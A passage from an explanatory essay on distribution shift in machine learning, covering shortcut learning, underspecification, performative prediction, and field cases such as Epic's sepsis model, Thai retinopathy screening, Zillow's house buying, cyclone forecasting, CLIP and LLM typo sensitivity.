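An example from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which a network has to tell cows from camels, shows why training produces such models. Suppose the two animals are equally common, and the landscape (green for cows, sandy for camels) matches the animal in 95% of the training pictures. Suppose also that the network can identify the animal correctly from its shape in 90%. A rule based on landscape is then wrong in 5% of the pictures and a rule based on shape in 10%, so a procedure that minimises training error will select the landscape rule.

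A network that can use both cues does no better than one that uses only the landscape. If the two cues err independently, the landscape is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of pictures, while the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, so the best policy is to follow the landscape whenever they disagree.

The landscape rule scores 95% on a test set from the same source, which supports this choice. But when somebody uses the network on pictures where each animal is equally likely to appear in either landscape, the landscape rule is right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The shape rule, which scored lower on the test set, would still be right 90% of the time.

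These numbers also illustrate the Ben-David bound. Suppose the two rules are the only candidates. The landscape rule's source error is 5%. The rules disagree on 14% of the old pictures and 50% of the new ones, so ½ d is 36%. The shape rule has the lowest combined error, 10% on the old pictures plus 10% on the new ones, so λ is 20%. The bound on the landscape rule's error on the new pictures is therefore 5% + 36% + 20% = 61%, and its actual error is 50%.

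Arjovsky and colleagues measured the effect with images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that read every digit correctly would score only 75%. They coloured the digits red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of one batch of training images and 90% of another. A standard network reached 87.4% accuracy on the training batches. On test images in which the colour matched only 10% of the labels, it scored 17.1%, far worse than guessing. A network that received the images in grey scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test.

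In these examples the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the real cue does. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that networks can also rely on a less accurate cue if it is easier to extract. In one of their artificial datasets the real cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Linear models showed little of this bias. In a version with pictures, an image network gave too much weight to the colour of a large circle and too little to the colour of a smaller but more informative square. This may be why backgrounds, which fill much of a photograph, are common shortcuts.

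Newer kinds of models also use shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models link a sentence's grammatical pattern to its subject area and rely on this link when answering. The study did not cover reasoning models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading associations in real images and found that even the best of 15 vision-language models often relied on them.

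Whether a feature is a harmful shortcut depends on where people use the model. Most cows stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues note that people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings. A farm that only photographs its own pastures is not harmed if its software relies on the landscape to recognise cows.

### Equal test scores, different models

In the cow example the training data favoured one rule over the other, but often the data favour neither. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently from one another when the data shift.

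The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, and early data determine only that rate. A rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. The first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. D'Amour and colleagues obtained forecasts that differed by orders of magnitude just by starting the fitting procedure from different values of D.

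They then turned to large networks, training 50 copies of a common image classifier on the ImageNet photographs and changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not help predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. But the differences between copies were small compared with the 56-point drop they shared, so underspecification explains why some copies did better than others on the pixelated images but hardly explains why they all did badly.

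Differences between copies of a model can matter in practice even when their average performance doesn't drop. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on this camera than on the standard test. Two copies had nearly identical calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) on the familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

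*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied a starker case, in which networks judged sequences of brackets. The training examples fit both the rule that every bracket closes properly and the rule that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The sequence ")(" satisfies only the second rule. On a test of such sequences, a network that learned the first rule scores 100% and one that learned the second scores 0%. Some training runs do not settle on one rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), some language models' accuracy on unfamiliar sentences swung up and down during training, while their accuracy on familiar ones stayed steady.

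D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases like the landscape rule, where the shortcut scores better in training. In those cases, every copy will tend to fail in the same way, and the developer needs different data or a different objective. With underspecification, several rules score equally well, so some copies may already be good, but the usual test can't identify them. If a vendor retrains the airline's refund agent and reports an unchanged test score, the new version may still decide unusual claims differently from the old one.

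### Shifts that deployment causes

Using a model can also change the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make the predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict illness partly to prevent it. If a hospital flags a patient as in danger and treats her in time, its records will show that she recovered. A later model trained on those records may rate similar patients as safe.

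Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining the model. If the model is performative, meaning that its predictions affect the outcomes it predicts, retraining changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues analyse this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose 70% of a risky group of borrowers would default if the bank's predictions had no effect. The bank charges higher interest when it predicts higher risk, so each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% adds 0.2 points to the actual risk. The bank predicts 70%, and 74% default. It retrains the model and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds, both figures settle at 75%. The model is now accurate on current data, but its use causes five of those 75 points.

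A bank that only wanted low error could go further and predict a default rate of about 83% for the risky group. If a safe group behaves in the mirror-image way, this prediction gives the lowest average squared error. Nearly 77% of the risky group then default, and these more lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe this in *Performative Prediction* as the difference between learning about a population and steering it.

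Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if changes in the model affect the data only weakly and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The loss functions of neural networks are generally not strongly convex, so the guarantee does not cover them.

Fraud is harder still, because the people whose behaviour the model predicts are trying to defeat it. Suppose the refund agent readily approves claims that mention a death in the family, and 95 of every 100 such claims are genuine. Others learn of this, and 90 people who are owed nothing add the phrase to their claims. Now only 95 of 190 are genuine, so the phrase, like the landscape behind the cows, is no longer a reliable cue. If the airline retrains the agent to ignore the phrase, fraudsters will stop using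 it, it will become informative again, and the agent may learn to rely on it again the next time it is retrained. The airline can't correct for this in advance by reweighting, because it has no sample of Q until the agent is in service. Even an airline with stable routes and rules can face distribution shift once its customers learn how the agent decides.

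## How much do deployed prediction systems lose when conditions change?

Measuring how much accuracy a deployed system loses under distribution shift requires comparing its predictions with what happened. Hospitals are a good place to do this because they buy prediction software from outside vendors and record how each patient fared.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

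*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

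Moving to a new hospital explains only part of that gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest two other likely causes in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic had compared the model's predictions with nonclinical labels, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so this input is a shortcut that is of little use as a warning.

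The results also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the original model, from slightly worse than chance to good. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, attributes such variation in medical AI to differences in patients, practice and data quality.

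In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study covered 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, with the original model running in the background for comparison. The original scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version had scored 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, so this time performance did not generally drop outside them. All four systems had tuned the new version first, so it is unclear from the study how much of the improvement came from tuning and how much from a better model. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

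Even after tuning, the new version behaved differently at each site:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

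With these settings, a patient who scores 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would miss more cases. Oregon's false alarm rate is three times MetroHealth's, but a larger share of its alerts are correct because sepsis is more than three times as common there. This is the same arithmetic as in the screening test for two populations.

The AUROC also doesn't measure the workload of the staff, who have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each real case if they want to catch sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The Michigan study also excluded the 30% of patients with sepsis who met the criteria before the model could produce a reliable score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* covered 31,951 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.86 for the new version when it counted each patient once, but 0.62 when it counted every prediction.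 That difference is larger than the gap between Epic's original claims and the Michigan result. A vendor's figure is therefore comparable with a hospital's only if both counted the same thing.

### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Another example is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. In the laboratory it was more than 90% accurate, according to *MIT Technology Review* (2020), and it could give a result in under ten minutes, whereas Thai patients sometimes waited ten weeks for a specialist's reading.

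Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used the system. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a quality threshold, and *MIT Technology Review* reported that it rejected more than a fifth of them. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The system also needed an internet connection, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

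This was a covariate shift, since the photographs had changed but the disease had not. Its main visible effect was that the system gave no answer for some photographs, and people are wrong to cite the case as proof that laboratory accuracy disappears in the field. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Among 7,651 patients at nine sites, the system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the retina specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%. Both cleared about 95% of the patients without such disease.

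The system remained accurate after the move, but lighting, bandwidth and travel caused problems that an accuracy figure may not reflect. The study excluded patients whose eyes nobody could photograph, and the 31.5% of patients it referred onward included some whose images the system couldn't grade.

By October 2024, Google's diabetic retinopathy model had supported more than 600,000 screenings, and Google's partners planned six million free ones over ten years, according to *Google Licenses Diabetic Retinopathy AI for Free Screenings in India and Thailand* (Ophthalmology Breaking News, 2024). The model has since done well in a very different population. It found every case that needed referral in a First Nations group in the Pilbara, a remote part of Australia, with a specificity near 95%, according to *Advancements in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* (ReachMD, 2025).

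### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, used its price models to buy houses, which it repaired and resold. On November 2, 2021, it announced that it would close this business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

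Distribution shift explains some of this. House prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic, and then the rise slowed. A house with the same rooms and address was now worth a different amount than recent sales implied, which is a concept shift. Zillow also had to predict prices several months ahead, so it bought many more houses before it could see its errors.

Another part of the loss would have occurred in a stable market. Suppose Zillow offers to buy houses at its estimated values, which are 10% too high for half of the houses and 10% too low for the rest. The average error is zero, but if owners accept only the offers that are too high, Zillow overpays by 10% on every house it buys. A test on all houses would not reveal this overpayment, because it would also count the houses whose owners rejected low offers.

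*The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021 that Zillow had tried to catch up with its rival Opendoor by offering more for houses than its own models and analysts suggested. Management, not the models, was responsible for that and for the decision to buy thousands of houses before the forecasts had proved accurate. Opendoor faced the same market and kept buying, which suggests that the shift alone didn't force Zillow out. But Opendoor lost more than $1 billion in 2022, when the market turned again, so market shifts still did harm. I know of no public accounting that divides Zillow's loss among these causes.

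### Does accuracy at home carry over?

A hospital choosing among ten programs often knows only how each performed on its developer's data. This would be enough to choose well if the programs ranked the same at new sites.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that they often do. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested each one on data from its training distribution and on data from elsewhere, such as satellite pictures from later years. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often fell close to a straight line,

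Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) + b,

where a and b depend on the pair of datasets. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and it stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. For 219 ImageNet models and a new set of photographs collected in the same way, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. Larger training sets and longer training moved models along the line but not off it.

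Models on such a line can still lose a lot of accuracy. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, for example, a model that is right 90% of the time under the original conditions is right 78% of the time under the new ones, and a model that starts at 95% falls to 87%. The better model's lead grows from five points to nine. If the pattern holds, it is much more useful to a buyer than the Ben-David bound.

A model's accuracy on data like its training data doesn't always predict its accuracy elsewhere. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue slides, using slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The hospitals stained and scanned their slides differently.

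Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are sometimes less accurate when conditions change. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced it by adding wrong labels to training data that also contained a misleading cue. The pattern disappeared when they stopped training before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

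### The best model on average

A good average in a new setting can also hide a group of cases on which the models that were more accurate in the original setting are less accurate. To find such groups, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which examples from a new setting each model got right. They then used a search procedure to select the examples on which higher accuracy in the original setting went with lower accuracy in the new one.

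They found such groups in every dataset they report. The largest ranged from 6% of the outside data, for sketches of objects, to about 75%, for chest X-rays. The correlation between models' accuracy at home and their accuracy outside was 0.86 across all 71,433 outside X-rays, but −0.60 within a group of 55,000 of them. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, or with a widened central chest.

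MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. That range describes how the models compare with each other, not how often the best one fails. The researchers counted a group if the correlation between models' accuracy in the original setting and their accuracy on that group was −0.3 or lower. At −0.3, accuracy in the original setting explains only 9% of the differences between models. The best model on average may also trail only slightly. If it scores 80% on three quarters of the patients, where a rival scores 81%, and 90% on the rest, where the rival scores 70%, it trails on most patients but is still the better choice overall, with 82.5% accuracy against 78.25%.

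The reversals are real rather than artifacts of the search, at least for models that share the same training data. With only two models, a search could nearly always find a group of examples on which the less accurate model wins. For example, suppose model A is right on 90 of 100 examples and model B on 85, with 10 that only A gets right and 5 that only B gets right. If the 10 are removed, B is right on 85 of the remaining 90 and A on 80. But Salaudeen and colleagues selected their groups using some models and confirmed the reversal on others, including models with a different architecture, for which the effect was weaker. Groups of the same size picked at random showed the usual positive correlation.

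They did not appear in vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. The researchers tested these models without first training them on the home data. The models' correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected groups. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because the home data may be as unfamiliar to these models as the outside data, or both may have been in their original training data.

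A hospital can't run this search before buying a system, because the search requires correct answers for the new patients. But it can break down the results of a local trial by diagnosis instead of relying on the average.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In most field studies, several things change at once. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) changed only the training data for FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further. They trained two versions on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one, they removed every sample with a strong tropical cyclone, roughly Category 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale. For the other, they kept those samples and removed the same number of others at random. They trained each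 version five times from different starting weights and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

A cyclone's central air pressure falls as the storm strengthens. In this dataset, Category 5 means a pressure below 970 hectopascals, and the version of the model trained without strong cyclones had no tropical examples below 988. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts from the versions trained on strong storms fell below 970. The version trained without them predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and its forecasts stayed above 980 for five days. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken to within the range of that data. A forecaster relying on this version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that anything was wrong.

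The same model predicted the storms' paths and global weather about as well as the full version. Sun and colleagues explain that a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. A single storm can therefore resemble a model's training data in one respect and be out-of-distribution in another.

AI forecasts can also be less accurate when a storm takes an unfamiliar path. Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better overall than conventional models, which calculate the weather from physical equations. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that it did worse than those models on the rare storms that turn abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

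FourCastNet generalised to some extent. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data only for the western Pacific, the model could still forecast intense storms there because it had learned from storms in other oceans. It matched the version trained on all the data on 3 of 13 storms and did somewhat worse on the rest. Storms outside the tropics did not help, although many had equally low pressure, because a different physical process drives them. Whether the training examples shared the same mechanism mattered more than where they came from.

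The experiment covers one type of event and one fairly old model, which the researchers chose because it was cheap to train. They expect newer models to have the same limitation, since these learn in much the same way, but they did not test any.

### Systems that held up

Newer AI weather models have done well on real cyclones, including severe ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with the European weather centre's physics-based system, which runs many slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes. Google DeepMind's FGN forecast storm position more accurately than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately, but it tended to underestimate peak wind speeds, which the physics-based system forecast better.

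Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that DeepMind's hurricane model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season through September 6, by up to 30% five days ahead. It also predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts did, so the weakness that Chalumeau and colleagues found need not be permanent. Neither result refutes Sun and colleagues, because a strong storm is not out-of-distribution for a model that has trained on others like it.

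Medicine has a comparable success, with stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the AI group had easier cases. The trial ran within Swedish screening, so it doesn't show how the software would do in a country with other machines and other patients.

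In the successful systems, the relation between input and answer is fairly stable, because tumours and winds, unlike house prices, don't behave differently when a market turns. They also had recent or local information. Every weather forecast starts from the current state of the atmosphere, DeepMind fine-tuned FGN on the European centre's operational data, and hospitals tuned Epic's second model on their own patients.

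In most of these cases, people also made the final decision. Radiologists read the mammograms, and retina specialists checked the Thai photographs. Human review can't be sufficient, though, because clinicians also received the alerts from Epic's first model, and someone sorting through dozens of false alarms may miss the model's mistakes. It is hard to say which of these features matters most, because the cases are few and all well known.

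### Are published failures a fair sample?

Nobody knows how often deployed systems fail, because most never appear in a published study. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Epic's first model had been on the market for about three years before the Michigan study, and its second for about four years before the first outside study at several health systems. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found little published data on how algorithms for diabetic eye disease perform after deployment.

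The existing studies are probably biased in both directions. Vendors have reason to publish good results, and a hospital that switches off a bad model has little reason to write about it. But the failure of a famous product makes a more interesting paper than an ordinary success.

Measured performance also depends on which hospitals are studied. Large academic centres run many of these studies, and they treat unusually complicated patients. Epic's second model did worse at the two sites that consisted only of such centres, Michigan and Oregon, than at the two that included community or safety-net hospitals. Michigan, where it did worst, was also the source of the best-known criticism of the first model. The Michigan results alone would have understated how well the software worked elsewhere.

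Weather forecasting has less of this problem. Agencies archive their forecasts and observe the storms that follow, so researchers can score a model on a whole season, including the storms it got wrong.

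## Has training on very large datasets removed the problem?

FourCastNet forecast the strongest cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. Developers of general-purpose AI have applied this remedy at the largest scale they can afford. They first train a model on a large part of the public web (pretraining) and then adapt it to particular jobs, hoping that almost nothing a user sends will be unlike the training data. In the notation of distribution shift, P(x) would then be well above zero for nearly every input x that people care about.

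Even if pretraining on very large datasets worked perfectly, it would not prevent concept shift, where the right answers change. If an airline changed its refund policy last week, older text won't include the change. But pretraining could in principle remove most of the harm from covariate shift, where the inputs change and the right answers stay the same.

### Why CLIP coped better with new kinds of picture

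The first strong support for this hope came from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned to match 400 million images from the internet with the text that accompanied them, whereas earlier classifiers learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs. To classify a picture, a user lists possible descriptions and CLIP picks the one that fits best, so it needs no ImageNet training.

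*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) tested CLIP on seven collections of pictures that differ from ImageNet, including sketches and other artwork. A standard network trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these collections as on ImageNet. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other collections by up to 75%.

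This was more than the usual benefit of a better model. As Miller and colleagues found, models often fall on a line that links accuracy at home with accuracy elsewhere. Researchers measure how far a model f rises above that line by its effective robustness,

ρ(f) = accuracy elsewhere − β(accuracy at home),

where β gives the accuracy that the line predicts. CLIP was well above the line. On a remake of the ImageNet test, most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points and CLIP lost 6.

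CLIP lost this advantage when Radford and colleagues adapted it to ImageNet. They fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features, using the ImageNet training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the other collections fell slightly.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the greater variety of its training images. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the website Flickr. They trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both ended up close to the same line, so learning from language did not explain the robustness. Dataset size did not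 explain it either, because it only moves a model along the line. Language helped only indirectly, by letting developers use varied images that nobody had sorted into classes.

Variety could help in two ways. It might teach a network what a dog looks like in general, so that it recognises a dog in a style of drawing it has never met. Or the varied data might simply include drawings of dogs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these explanations by training CLIP models from scratch on web images that they had sorted into photographs and "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They also removed misplaced images from the tests. Each model in this table trained on 57 million images:

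| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The proportion lost was about the same whether the model trained on 4 million images or 57 million, which suggests that a larger collection of photographs would not have solved the problem.

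In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, CLIP still did well after they removed near-copies of the test drawings from its training data. That seemed to show the opposite, but at least 11 million other renditions remained in the data.

The model trained only on photographs still recognized drawings poorly, but it did learn something about them, since 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models with more photographs in their training data needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

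Radford and colleagues had expected something like this. They wrote that CLIP's way around brittleness relies on the assumption that "all data will be effectively in-distribution", which they called naive. Their example was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. CLIP read 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a very simple statistical model that works directly on the pixels. CLIP was good at reading printed text, but its 400 million training images included almost none like those digits.

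### Typing errors and speech transcripts

Language models have since trained on much larger collections, which include plenty of careless writing. One might expect typing errors to be harmless to them. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put this to the test with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. They changed the spelling of one word in twenty in the questions:

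| Model | Original questions | 5% of words mistyped | Increase in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% | 41% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% | 55% |

The most accurate model lost the fewest points, but its errors increased by the largest proportion. It lost accuracy even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. The losses were somewhat smaller on a version of the exam designed to keep its questions out of training data. Some of the loss may therefore come from models failing to match the altered questions to wording they had memorised.

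Suresh and colleagues also looked for signs of unfamiliarity inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal state x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It computes

z = r(Wx + b), and then x̂ = Dz,

where r replaces negative numbers with zero, z lists how strongly each feature is present, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training chooses W, b and D to minimise

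‖x − Dz‖² + λ · Σ z_i.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. If an input is unlike anything in the training data, the model's internal state should take more features to describe, or the reconstruction should be worse.

It is hard to find an input that is definitely new to a model trained on the web, so the researchers first trained a very small language model on simple stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word of a new story, the number of active features in a middle layer rose by nearly 30%. The increase was gradual and nearly linear, with no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text. In Llama, too, more features became active as typos increased and accuracy fell.

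In the small model, a score that combines unusual features with reconstruction error averaged 528 for normal stories and 569 for stories with typos in half the words. When a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped heavily with those for normal text. The score can therefore show that a collection of texts has shifted, but it probably predicts poorly whether one lightly mistyped message will cause trouble.

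Speech recognition produces similar errors by accident. Llama answered 60.0% of questions about written passages correctly, but only 49.5% when given automatic transcripts of the same passages read aloud. Suresh and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) so that its features for transcripts resembled its features for clean text. Accuracy rose to 58.3% on transcripts and 67.9% on clean text, so the gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6. The fine-tuning made the model better at the task but only slightly less sensitive to the errors.

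### New users and hidden differences

Companies often fine-tune a pretrained model on conversations with their own customers. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied what happens when the customers change. They took English prompts sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and divided them by date, type of user and location. They fine-tuned 81 models, with 7 to 14 billion weights each, on different parts of this data. Each model then answered prompts from another part, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was better than that of a model trained on that part.

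When only the date differed, the outsider lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37% and tied the rest. It lost 87% and won 2% when the type of user differed, and lost 88% and won 1% when the location differed. Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a 73% average loss. This is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy, and the losing answer may have been only slightly worse.

The size of the shift doesn't explain this pattern. By the researchers' main measure, prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high across user types. The study's design may explain part of the difference. In the comparisons over time, the home model's data also covered all the earlier months, so both models had trained on much the same material. Frequent users also tended to send the same template repeatedly, so a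 model trained on their prompts would have had many examples of it. An airline that fine-tunes a small model on last year's chats might therefore lose little performance by next spring, but more when it opens routes to a new country.

Sometimes the text of a request doesn't show what has changed. Suppose many customers write "my flight was cancelled and I want my money back", but some have already accepted another flight by phone and are owed nothing. Those who have rebooked make up 10% of these customers in an ordinary week and 50% after a storm. An agent that sees only the message and always pays is right 90% of the time in the ordinary week and 50% after the storm. But the messages are the same in both weeks, so if we reweight the old data by its text, the estimated accuracy is still 90%.

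Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, derive a limit on how misleading such an estimate can be:

worst expected loss = adjusted estimate + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

Here σ measures how badly the visible information predicts the model's losses, and ν grows as the weights on the old data become more unequal. C_Y and C_D measure how much the hidden variables would improve the predictions of the losses and of the weights, and ρ (unrelated to the effective robustness above) measures how closely those two improvements are related. An evaluator can calculate σ and ν from the data but has to assume plausible values for the other three, so the formula shows only how bad things could be for an assumed strength of the hidden variables.

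Lin and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1 with problems from school maths competitions, which the model had probably seen in training, and with altered versions of them. The standard adjusted estimates were too optimistic, more so when the alteration changed the problem's logic than when it changed only surface details such as the numbers. In this case a human reader could see the difference in the text, but the numerical summaries used for the adjustment left out much of it.

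### Detectors that are confidently wrong

Mistakes can do more harm in software that detects AI-written text, because they can lead to false accusations against students. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built detectors from RoBERTa, a fairly small pretrained language model. They trained each detector on human and machine texts from nine kinds of source, such as news summaries and restaurant reviews, and tested it on a tenth kind. The detectors rated 60.4% of 5,000 human-written texts from unfamiliar sources as at least 95% likely to be machine-written.

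Yet the detectors' average AUROC was high, at 0.93, because they usually ranked a machine text above a human one. On unfamiliar sources, most of the human texts also scored close to 100%, so a fixed threshold fails, as it can with sepsis alerts.

Training on more sources did not reliably help. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three pooled public collections and tested them on a fourth. On peer reviews, the best pooled detector scored an AUROC of 0.997, almost as good as one trained on peer reviews. On the most varied collection, it scored only 0.61, compared with 0.98 for a detector trained on that collection. On academic texts, it scored 0.83, lower than the 0.92 scored by a detector trained on a single other collection.

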